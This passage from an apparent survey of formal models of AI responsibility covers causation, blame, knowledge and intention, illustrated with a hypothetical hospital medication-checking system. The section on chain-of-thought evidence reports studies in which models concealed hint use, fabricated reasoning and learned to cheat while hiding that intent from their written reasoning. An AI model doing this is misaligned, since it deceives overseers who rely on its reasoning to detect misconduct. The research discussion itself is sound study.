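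This can change B's score a great deal. Suppose that a careful checker would have looked up the patient's weight, found the dose to be above the recommended limit, and known that half of such orders do harm. With the same costs as before, B's blameworthiness for letting the order through is

0.5 × (10 − 5) / 10 = 0.25

instead of 0.01. B has done exactly the same thing in both calculations.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticizes earlier causal frameworks for not accounting for what agents are expected to know. This is unfair to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition lets users supply whatever probabilities they think most appropriate, though it doesn't help them choose. Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue about the choice. In their example, a patient dies after a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's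 degree of blame is 0 if calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if calculated from the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. They add that some legal theories consider what the agent believed after the act, when the patient's death has made the drug more likely to be the cause.

The main argument for using reasonable beliefs is that ignorance would otherwise be rewarded. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* adopts such an objective standard so that nobody can escape responsibility through incomplete documentation or poor safety assessment. Without such a standard, B's vendor could cut B's score from 0.25 to 0.01 by removing the patient's weight from the data B reads.

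But it would be odd to call a program careless about data it never received. If the weight was in B's input and B ignored it, B should have reached the careful checker's estimate of 0.5. If the hospital never connected B to the weight records, the 0.5 is better evidence against the hospital than against B. To represent this difference, the causal model needs a variable for what B received and another for whoever decided what B would receive.

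### The chance of harm or the chance of causing it

Even people who agree on the probabilities may disagree about which one the agent should have kept low. Beckers compares two existing answers, restating both in terms of causal models. Under both, an agent that caused an outcome is responsible if it believed that another action would have lowered the relevant probability. For Braham and van Hees, this is the probability that the agent's action causes the outcome. In the condition Beckers draws from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, it is the probability that the outcome occurs, whatever causes it.

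These conditions usually give the same result, because the best way to avoid causing something is often to make it less likely. They give different results in Beckers's example of a bomb with two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin who controls switch 2 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will turn on switch 1. The assassin turns on switch 2, the colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

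| Assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that the choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If switch 2 is on, the assassin's choice causes the explosion only when switch 1 is off, since otherwise detonator 3 sets off the bomb regardless of switch 2. If switch 2 is off, the bomb explodes only when switch 1 is on. Leaving switch 2 off then counts as a cause, because detonator 1 also works and needs switch 2 to be off. The assassin therefore minimised the chance of causing the explosion by turning switch 2 on, even though this made the explosion certain. Braham and van Hees's condition excuses the assassin, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does not. Beckers gets the same figures from NESS, his own counterfactual NESS and Halpern's 2015 definition, so the 0.6 does not depend on which of these definitions of causation is used.

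Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition also fails when two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither shot raises the chance of death, so neither sniper is responsible under this condition, which Beckers calls unacceptable. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, both are responsible, since each could have avoided causing the death by not shooting.

Beckers therefore puts the two conditions in order. In his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a counterfactual NESS cause of it and the agent believed that some alternative either

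- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left the outcome equally likely and made the agent less likely to cause it.

The bomber meets the condition on the chance of the outcome, and both snipers meet the condition on the chance of causing it. If A1 and A2 are copies of one program, each certain that the other will order a dose it knows to be wrong, they also meet the condition on the chance of causing the outcome, though their blameworthiness was 0.

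Because the order is strict, an agent can escape responsibility for an outcome that the agent was almost certain to cause. Suppose that one sniper thinks the victim is certain to die if the other shoots alone, but sees a one in a thousand chance that their own shot will miss and its noise will spoil the other's aim. By this sniper's estimate, shooting makes death very slightly less likely, so neither condition applies and the sniper is not responsible for the killing. Beckers could allow for small differences in the chance of the outcome, but that would require a threshold.

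Beckers's degree of responsibility is less abrupt. It compares the action with the best alternative and adds the rise in the chance of the outcome to α times the rise in the chance of causing it, where α is a weight that the modeller chooses. Two snipers who are each certain that the other will shoot get α each. Suppose instead that one sniper shoots nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, that both know this, and that both shoot. The reliable sniper gets 0.9 + α and the unreliable one gets 0.1 + α. Beckers cites experiments in which either agent's act was enough for the outcome, and people also assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically.

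Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, and Beckers defines it without considering the downsides of preventing harm. If B lets through an order with a 0.02 chance of harm and harm follows, B is responsible no matter how much delay blocking the order would have caused.

### Agents that know too much

The logics of Naumov and Tao and Ramírez Abarca share some standard principles about knowledge. One is the axiom

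K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

which means that an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Another is the rule that agents know everything the logic can prove. Together they credit every agent with all the logical consequences of what it knows, a problem that philosophers call logical omniscience.

Suppose B's input gives the patient's weight as 20 kilograms, the limit as 15 milligrams per kilogram and the order as 400 milligrams. The limit for this patient is 300 milligrams, so the dose is too high. Under the logic, B knows this even if it never did the multiplication. That is reasonable for a checker, which ought to do that calculation. But B would also count as knowing about a danger that followed from the interactions of thirty drugs and took a week to compute, which would be unreasonable.

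Both logics also assume that an agent always knows when it does not know something, but an overconfident doctor does not. Probabilities raise a similar difficulty, because the numbers in an epistemic state must obey the laws of probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that language models cannot report confidence levels that obey these laws.

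### What does a language model know?

If B is a language model, an investigator has to decide which situations it could tell apart or what probabilities it assigned, and there is no agreed test for either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn only to predict tokens, the pieces of text they process, and so have at most beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, B could never know that a dose was wrong. But a system may need to represent facts about doses to predict medical text well, so its training does not settle whether B could know this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also denies that models have unified, human-like beliefs, but allows the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, which are all the formulas require.

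*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests one such role. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects imperfectly, estimates it from a model's answers to many prompts, and checks whether the estimate predicts what the model will do. For highly capable models, it does, at least in the simple decision problems tested, and the probability a model states is a fairly good measure of the belief.

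Other results are less encouraging. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked models for a probability from 0 to 100 and tested how well it predicted whether they would fail. The stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. Signals read from inside the models reached 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item was a better predictor, at 0.86 to 0.93, so the internal signals mostly reflected how hard the item was for any model. The models tested included Llama 3.1, from 2024, which may partly explain the conflict with the more favourable result.

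Asking B after the accident whether it knew would not help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves consistently, but their descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them.

An investigator could instead question a copy of B. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if at least one of many variants of a question, including 30 paraphrases, draws a correct answer. This may work for the name of a drug, but not for "is this dose too high?", since a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 30 attempts. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* describes a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, under which an attributed belief must meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use seems the most relevant to responsibility.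 The investigator could test for it by changing only the patient's weight in the copy's input and seeing whether the copy's decision changed.

Another option is to avoid the model's inner workings by treating two situations as indistinguishable whenever B would receive the same input in both. A log of B's inputs is then enough to evaluate K. But because of logical omniscience, K then covers everything that follows from the input, so it describes what B could have known. That may be enough to show negligence. However, the United States Model Penal Code, which Naumov and Tao cite, separates acting negligently from acting knowingly, and the log of inputs does not show whether a checker recognised the order as wrong or never compared the dose with the weight.

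## What did the agent intend?

An agent can know that its order will harm a patient without placing the order for that purpose. Suppose A1 in the dose example knew the dose was too high. It might have wanted to injure the patient. It might have wanted to relieve severe pain and accepted the injury as a side effect. Or it might have decided against the order but sent it anyway because of a fault. A1 knows the same facts and causes the same harm in all three cases, but most people would judge them very differently.

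The fault raises the question of whether A1 intended the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intended an act if it performed the act, had at least one other option, and expected no other option to give it more utility. A person having an epileptic seizure has no other option, so they do not intend the seizure. In another of their examples, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man would have preferred not to hit a stranger, so he did not intend to run over the pedestrian or for his uncle to die in that way.

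This definition assumes that people do what they think best. If a smoker believes it would be better not to light another cigarette but lights it anyway, the act does not count as intended. Language models raise a similar difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random. A model might block an order on one run and let it through on the next, and at most one of those acts could count as intended unless the two were equally good.

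### Means and side effects

In the other two cases A1 intended its order, and the question is which outcomes it intended. Philosophers often use the trolley problem to study this question. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In the looped version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people, so they survive only if the trolley hits the man and stops. People tend to find pulling the lever less acceptable here, although the same number die.

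The usual explanation is that on the loop track, hitting the man is a means of saving the five, whereas on the ordinary side track, his death is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, an old moral rule, permits an act with a bad effect if the agent intends the good effects, does not intend the bad one as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the bad. Applying the doctrine requires a definition of intention that separates the two cases.

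### Settling the outcome in advance

Under a simple test, an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this test can fail when an agent wants more than one outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. The test works if Louis wants only Rufus dead. But if he wants both dead, he might still have planted the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, or to kill Rufus if Sibella were. Under the test, he then intended neither death.

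Their own definition allows several outcomes to be settled together. Take an act a, a set of outcome variables O, and a set REF(a) of other acts to compare it with. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

- If the variables in O′ already had the values that a would give them, some act in REF(a) would have at least as much expected utility as a.
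- No smaller part of O′ meets that condition.

Louis loses 200 units of utility if he goes to jail. Suppose he has a 0.1 chance of going to jail if he plants the bomb and no chance otherwise, so the risk of jail lowers the expected utility of planting it by 20 units. Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis if he wants only Rufus dead, and each death is worth 50 if he wants both dead. The table gives his expected utility.

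| | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb | 80 | 80 |
| Does not plant it | 0 | 0 |
| Does not plant it, Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 |
| Does not plant it, Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 |
| Does not plant it, both die anyway | 100 | 100 |

When Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, because not planting it would be worth 100 to him and planting it 80. Guaranteeing both deaths would also remove his reason, but guaranteeing Rufus's is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect. When Louis wants both dead and only one death is guaranteed, not planting the bomb is worth 50 to him, so he would still plant it. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

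The same method works for the ordinary trolley problem. Suppose the person at the lever assigns each death a utility of −1, so pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it gives −5. If the five were already safe, leaving it would give 0, which is better than −1, so the person would not pull it. The person therefore intends to save the five. If the man would die either way, leaving the lever would give −6, which is worse than −1, so the person would still pull it. The person therefore does not intend his death.

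In the loop case, whether the person at the lever intends to kill the man depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops. If the man were going to be hit whatever the person did, the trolley would stop and only he would die. Leaving the lever alone would then be exactly as good as pulling it, and a tie is enough for the hit to count as intended. If only his death were fixed in this way, leaving the lever alone would still let the trolley kill the five. The person therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model instead has one variable for both the hit and the death, the person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. But a robber who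 shoots a guard to stop him raising the alarm could use the same distinction to claim that he intended the bullet to hit the guard but did not intend the guard's death.

An extra variable can also add an intention. A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 units each, and studying costs her 1. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. No minimal set contains the job, so by the definition she does not intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. This gives the right answer, but whether she intends to get a job should not depend on whether the modeller includes that variable.

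### The acts used for comparison

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject the obvious choice for REF(a), every other act open to the agent, because of cases like Daniel's. Daniel is a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1 unit. One programme would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1 unit. Daniel chooses the first, which gives him 8 units. If the 5 schools were guaranteed support whatever he did, he would switch to the second programme, which would then give him 9. He would not switch if the 4 clinics were guaranteed support instead. Compared with all his options, then, he intended to support only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intended to support both, because guaranteed support for only the schools or only the clinics would not make up for the 8 units he would lose.

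Doing nothing is not always the right comparison either. Suppose someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but lose a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. The person values each life at 10 units and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George gives 9 units and saving the other two gives 8.5, so the person saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the person intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, the person intends to protect the shoes too, because if the shoes were safe either way, saving two people would be better than saving one.

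Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the set of acts used for comparison include the default act, which is often doing nothing, and sometimes the act that society regards as moral. They accept that people may disagree about the right set. The choice matters in a dispute. A lawyer for the person with the new shoes would compare rescuing George only with doing nothing, to present the client as a rescuer.

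Letting an order through may be B's default, so the comparison has to be with blocking. If B lets orders through only to save a pharmacist's time, it intends to save time and does not intend the harm. It may still be blameworthy, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not depend on intention. Their degree of praiseworthiness does depend on intention, so an agent gets no praise for a good outcome it did not intend.

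### Intention in stit logic

Ramírez Abarca adds an operator to stit logic, Iφ, meaning "the agent intended φ". The model represents each intention as a set of situations that the agent could not rule out before choosing. Any two of these sets must share at least one situation, so the agent cannot intend both an outcome and its opposite. Iφ is true if φ holds in every situation in at least one of the sets.

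Motivational responsibility then has two forms:

Active: K[α]φ ∧ I[α]φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ

Passive: φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K[α]¬φ

An agent is actively responsible in this sense if it knowingly and intentionally saw to the outcome and could have knowingly prevented it. An agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurred, the agent knowingly and intentionally refrained from guaranteeing that the outcome would not occur, and the agent could have knowingly prevented it. B meets both formulas if it decides after the orders have arrived, recognises the wrong dose, and lets the dose through because it wants the patient harmed.

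The trolley is a harder test. Just as agents in this logic know all the logical consequences of what they know, they intend all the logical consequences of what they intend. The logic also has the axiom

□Kφ → Iφ

which means that an agent intends whatever it knows to be true no matter what it chooses. B would therefore intend the patient to weigh 20 kilograms, if it knew that this was the patient's weight. That oddity does no damage by itself, since B could not have prevented the weight and so is not responsible for it. But the axiom also covers known links between outcomes. Suppose the person at the lever is certain that the man will die if the trolley takes the side track, and that diverting it is the only way to save the five. Anyone who intends to see to the rescue then also intends to see to the man's death, and is motivationally responsible for it, on the ordinary track as much as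 on the loop.

In *A Stit Logic of Intentionality* (2023), Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss Cohen and Levesque's standard example of a side effect, in which a patient goes to the dentist for a filling and expects pain but does not intend it. They argue that if pain followed logically from a filling, no possible situation would contain the filling without the pain, and they doubt that anyone could then intend only the filling. This is a fair defence of closure under logical consequence, but it does not cover the trolley case, where the person at the lever knows that the man will die but his death does not follow logically from diverting the trolley.

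The formulas also fail when the man's death is uncertain. Suppose he has a small chance of jumping clear. Pulling the lever no longer guarantees his death, so nobody who pulls it is actively responsible, not even an enemy who hopes he dies. If he does die, the enemy and a reluctant rescuer are both passively responsible, because both intended a choice that left him in danger. The operator could distinguish them, since "I death" may be true of the enemy and false of the rescuer. But the formulas apply the operator to [α]death, which requires a guarantee, so they do not capture this difference.

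Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, weaken the logic so that an agent can intend one outcome without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. In one of their examples, a citizen pays her taxes to avoid punishment. She knows that the monarch spends all tax money on official ceremonies, so paying her taxes is equivalent to funding ceremonies, but she does not intend to fund them. Khaitovich and Özgün add to each model the decision problem the agent is trying to solve. An agent intends φ if φ holds in every situation that would satisfy its intention and bringing about φ is at least a partial solution to its problem. An agent therefore intends a known consequence only if it also bears on the problem.

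This gives the right answer for a rescuer whose problem is only how to save the five. But a conscientious rescuer would also ask whether the man should die. Khaitovich and Özgün count an outcome as a partial solution when deciding for or against it is part of the agent's problem, so on their account this rescuer intends the man's death, while a rescuer who never considered it does not. A modeller could leave the man's death out of the conscientious rescuer's problem, but would then be deciding in advance whether the rescuer intends it, which the logic was meant to work out.

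### Finding the intentions of an AI agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention needs the agent's utilities and probabilities, and it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Stit logic needs a list of the agent's intentions. Developers rarely have this information for a neural network. There is also no agreed definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus an open problem and quotes Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook, which describes the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell".

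Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea to machine learning in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They ask why an agent chose its policy, or strategy, over another. The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the other policy just as good. As with Louis, several outcomes may have to be guaranteed together, in which case no smaller set can be enough. The guarantee can also be limited to certain circumstances, because an agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances and get it by luck in others.

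That last refinement corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition. They say that when an act can turn out in several ways, the agent intends the best result it considers possible. This explains why a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends a cure and not the patient's death. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and earns its reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot influence this, but it earns more from it than from any other outcome. Under the older definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition the opposite is true in both cases.

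They prove that an agent intends an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome. The proof uses the but-for test of causation, which creates a familiar problem. If each of Beckers's two snipers is certain that the other will kill the victim, neither counts as intending the death, even if both want it.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome affects its utility. If B's utility depends only on how fast it clears its queue, and harm to patients has no effect on the queue, B cannot intend to harm anyone, however many wrong orders it knowingly lets through. An agent whose utility ignores harm to patients is at least as dangerous as one that weighs their safety against speed, so finding that an agent had no bad intentions does little to show that it is safe. Ward and colleagues' definition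 also leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money.

To test what a system with unknown utilities intends, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Other researchers had trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change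 and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

Language models meet that condition only roughly. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit and, as expected, stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple. They also asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It did so, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating, or that the added words changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added words were meant only to establish that the outcome was already settled, but they also gave the model other information.

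An investigator who suspected A1 of wanting to harm the patient would have the same problem. The investigator could tell a copy of A1 that the patient is certain to suffer the harm anyway and see whether the copy still orders the dose. A malicious copy might stop because the dose is no longer needed to cause the harm, but a well-meaning copy might also stop because it infers from the warning that somebody has already given the patient too much.

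Later work has used the idea more loosely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Developers usually leave better evidence of their reasons than neural networks do, but this evidence concerns what the developers intended, and a model may learn aims that they did not choose, as the first CoinRun agent did. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal scholar Duff's definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that even agents that do not plan could meet these conditions, because training rewards them for the outcome and makes the acts that lead to it more likely. It concedes that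 this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. An investigator could read A1's intention directly from a log entry such as "the patient is in severe pain, so I will order the higher dose" only if the text identified every factor that causally affected the decision and correctly described how those factors led to it (*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). The paper warns that a model doing legal work could produce plausible reasoning that hides a bias learned in training.

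The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. In a common type of experiment, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether a model that uses the hint admits it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models admitted it less than 20% of the time, although such models are more faithful than others. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, and found cases where it made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given. The paper also cites work in which too much training pressure taught models to cheat while keeping their intent out of their written reasoning. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning may therefore remove the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating itself.

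Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds similar failures without them. It changes details of ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. The reasoning sometimes gives the wrong cause and sometimes leaves out an important one. For example, a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning did not mention it.

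Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that support this, along with later work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A1 might need written steps to work out a dose from thirty entries in a patient's notes, and those steps would be reasonable evidence of how it reached the number. They would be weaker evidence of why it chose to treat the pain, because it could have decided that before writing anything.

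An investigator can still use the text as a source of claims to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own explanations, changes the factors that a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes too. If A1 wrote that it ordered the dose because of severe pain, the investigator could give a copy the same notes with a low pain score. If the copy still ordered the dose, that would show that pain was not the whole reason. If it did not, the result would support A1's explanation, but would not show whether A1 had also considered the injury and accepted it.

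## What was the agent supposed to do?

Suppose the hospital in the dose example also runs a program that books beds. Checking orders is not its job, but its permissions let it block deliveries. Neither this program nor the checker B blocks the wrong dose. Either one alone could have kept the patient safe, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and is passively responsible for the harm. Most people would blame B much more, because the hospital installed B to catch wrong orders.

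Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality can distinguish the two programs, but only after a modeller has decided that blocking is normal for B and unusual for the other. Even a definition of duty may leave out agents' roles. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) say that one group had a duty to warn another if it knew how the other could have prevented the outcome. Their opening example is Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar killed in 1969 after telling a university psychologist that he planned to do so. California's Supreme Court later based the psychologist's duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a stranger who had overheard the conversation and knew how Tarasoff could stay safe would have had the same duty.

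Roles can also make someone responsible for things they did not cause. Beckers accepts that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship and a parent for a child's behaviour, but he sets such cases aside, and his own definition requires causation.

### Obligations computed from values

Ramírez Abarca adds obligations to stit logic by giving every history a number for how good it is. One option dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An agent's optimal options are those that no other option dominates. There are two kinds of obligation:

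- ⊙φ, "the agent objectively ought to see to it that φ", is true if every optimal option guarantees φ.
- ⊙ˢφ, "the agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ", applies the same test across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. To dominate another option, an option must do at least as well in every one of them.

Suppose the numbers measure how well the patient does, and B decides after a wrong order has arrived. Blocking is better for the patient, so B objectively ought to block. If B cannot tell this order from a right one, it has no subjective obligation to block, because blocking a right order would leave the patient untreated.

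The same calculation applies to A1. Not ordering the dose is never worse for the patient, and it is better if A2 does not order it and B does not block it. A1 therefore objectively ought not to have ordered the dose, and it can deserve blame for doing so even though, under the stit formulas, it is not responsible for the harm when all three agents choose at once.

Ramírez Abarca combines the two obligations into four levels of blame and praise. An agent that fails to do φ deserves the most blame at Level 1 and the least at Level 4, and an agent that does φ deserves praise on the same scale. The table shows how the levels apply to B when B fails to block an order.

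| Level | Objectively ought to block | Subjectively ought to block | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | B recognises the wrong dose |
| 2 | no | yes | B recognises the wrong dose but does not know that the patient has gone home, so nobody will take it |
| 3 | yes | no | B cannot tell the wrong order from a right one |
| 4 | no | no | B knows that the patient has gone home |

B therefore deserves more blame for passing an order that it should have thought dangerous but that could no longer hurt anyone than for passing a harmful order that looked right. That seems correct if blame concerns the agent's conduct rather than compensation.

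Within each level, blame is lowest if the agent is only causally responsible for the failure and highest if it also acted knowingly and intentionally. The degree of blame depends on how the modeller describes the failure. For example, at Level 3, B knowingly and intentionally left the order unblocked but did not knowingly harm the patient.

### The same obligation for everyone

None of this distinguishes B from the bed-booking program, because an obligation to do whatever has the best results applies to anyone in a position to help, regardless of their job. Both have an option that is better for the patient, so if both recognise the wrong dose, they both ought to block it and are both at Level 1.

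A modeller can free the bed-booking program from this duty only by changing the scores. Suppose the modeller scores a history 1 if B blocks the wrong order and 0 otherwise, whatever the bed-booking program does. B stays at Level 1, but the bed-booking program drops to Level 4 because its choice no longer affects the score. If the hospital had never asked B to check doses, the modeller would also leave B's conduct out of the score, which would put B at Level 4.

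But then the numbers no longer measure how well things go. A history in which the bed-booking program saves the patient scores 0, the same as one in which the patient is harmed. Adding even a tiny value for the patient's safety brings back the program's duty, because dominance depends on which history is better, not by how much.

### Duties that belong to particular agents

*Towards a Formalization of Responsibility* (De Lima, Royakkers and Dignum, 2008) attaches duties directly to agents. For each agent or coalition C, its models have a variable v_C, which is true when C has violated a duty. C is obliged to ensure φ if, whatever anyone does, v_C is true at the next step whenever φ is false. C has forward-looking responsibility for φ if it has this obligation and is able to bring φ about.

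In one example, a director makes an employee, Alice, responsible for keeping all the company's accounts positive. On Tuesday one account holds 10,000 euros and another holds 50. The company will spend 5,000 from the second account on Tuesday or Wednesday. Alice puts off transferring money into it until Wednesday, but the company spends the 5,000 on Tuesday, and the director blames her.

De Lima, Royakkers and Dignum prove that an agent with a forward-looking responsibility is to blame if it follows a strategy certain to fail. This gives the expected answer in the dose example. If harm to the patient puts B, but not the bed-booking program, in violation, then B is to blame for letting the wrong order through and the bed-booking program is not. The method requires no numbers, but someone has to decide whose duty it was to prevent the harm.

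The definition of blame includes a condition meant to represent intention, but that condition holds whenever the agent's strategy makes a violation certain, so it never excuses anyone. Requiring certainty is also a problem in Alice's case. If the model includes the possibility that the company waits until Wednesday, her delay did not make the failure certain, so she is not to blame. De Lima and colleagues also assume that Alice knew how the company's spending would affect the balance.

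*A Logic For Reasoning About Responsibility* (2010), by the same three authors, argues that obligations about results are not always an adequate guide to action, and proposes assigning responsibilities instead. Alice's position on Tuesday suggests why. A rule that forbids only acts certain to cause a violation would let her wait, although a sensible employee would make the transfer at once.

### When a team plan fails

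If agents have agreed on a plan, the plan itself specifies who was supposed to do what. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, define a team plan as a set of tasks, an order for them and an assignment of each task to an agent. They turn the plan into a causal model in which an agent performs a task if two things are true: earlier tasks have made it possible, and the agent intends to do it. In symbols, for an agent a and a task t,

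performed(t) = enabled(t) ∧ intends(a, t)

The causes of interest are failures of intention. Suppose that the smallest set of changes that would have saved the plan includes k variables, of which agent a controls m. The agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, or the highest such value if there are several sets. (The set also includes any variables that the modeller has to hold fixed.)

Their example is a road upgrade. One contractor is supposed to lay cables for traffic signals, and another is then supposed to surface the road over them. If the first lays the cables and the second never turns up, the second has a degree of 1. In a longer version, the second contractor also has to do preparatory work before the first can lay the cables, but nobody does anything and the road is not finished.

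| | Cable contractor | Surfacing contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cable contractor was willing to work | 0 | 1 |
| Cable contractor was unwilling | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An investigator cannot observe whether the cable contractor was willing to lay the cables, because it never got the chance. Alechina and colleagues handle this with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the possibilities. If the contractor was unwilling with probability 0.3, its degree of blame is 0.1. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it, which reduces the contractor's blame to 0.

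This approach separates B from the bed-booking program, which has a degree of 0 because it has no task in the plan for safe medication. B's own degree depends on how the hospital wrote the plan. Suppose A1 and A2 each have the task of verifying a dose before ordering it, B has the task of checking orders, and all three neglect their tasks. If the plan succeeds when either B checks or both ordering agents verify, B has a degree of 1 and the others have 1/2 each, as in the original causal model. If the plan requires all three tasks, each agent has a degree of 1/3. The second plan suits a hospital that counts a skipped check as a failure even when the order was right.

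Dividing the work differently also changes the result. If the plan listed the two lanes of the road as separate surfacing tasks, the unwilling cable contractor's degree would drop from 1/3 to 1/4, although neither contractor's behavior had changed. The model also assumes that agents can do their tasks, so it treats a crashed checker like one that refuses to work. Parker and colleagues point out that the method is much more specific than theirs because it covers only failures of a plan that the agents arranged in advance.

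### Roles that overlap, shift or conflict

Systems of AI agents increasingly assign roles explicitly. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a framework for organising groups of agents, each unit of work has a responsible agent, which carries it out, and a supervising agent, which by default reviews the result and remains accountable for the larger objective. The same agent can carry out some units and supervise others. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2020) combine task assignment with monitoring, so that a system can determine who is responsible for tasks left undone.

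A supervising agent resembles Beckers's captain because it answers for work that others do. Aldewereld (2016) gives the example of compulsory schooling, where children must attend but their parents are blamed if they do not. De Lima and colleagues' variables can mark the parents as in violation when a child is absent, but the parents count as blameworthy only if their own conduct made the absence certain, which it rarely does. Ramírez Abarca's logic has a similar problem with the captain, because an agent ought to see to something only if one of its options guarantees it.

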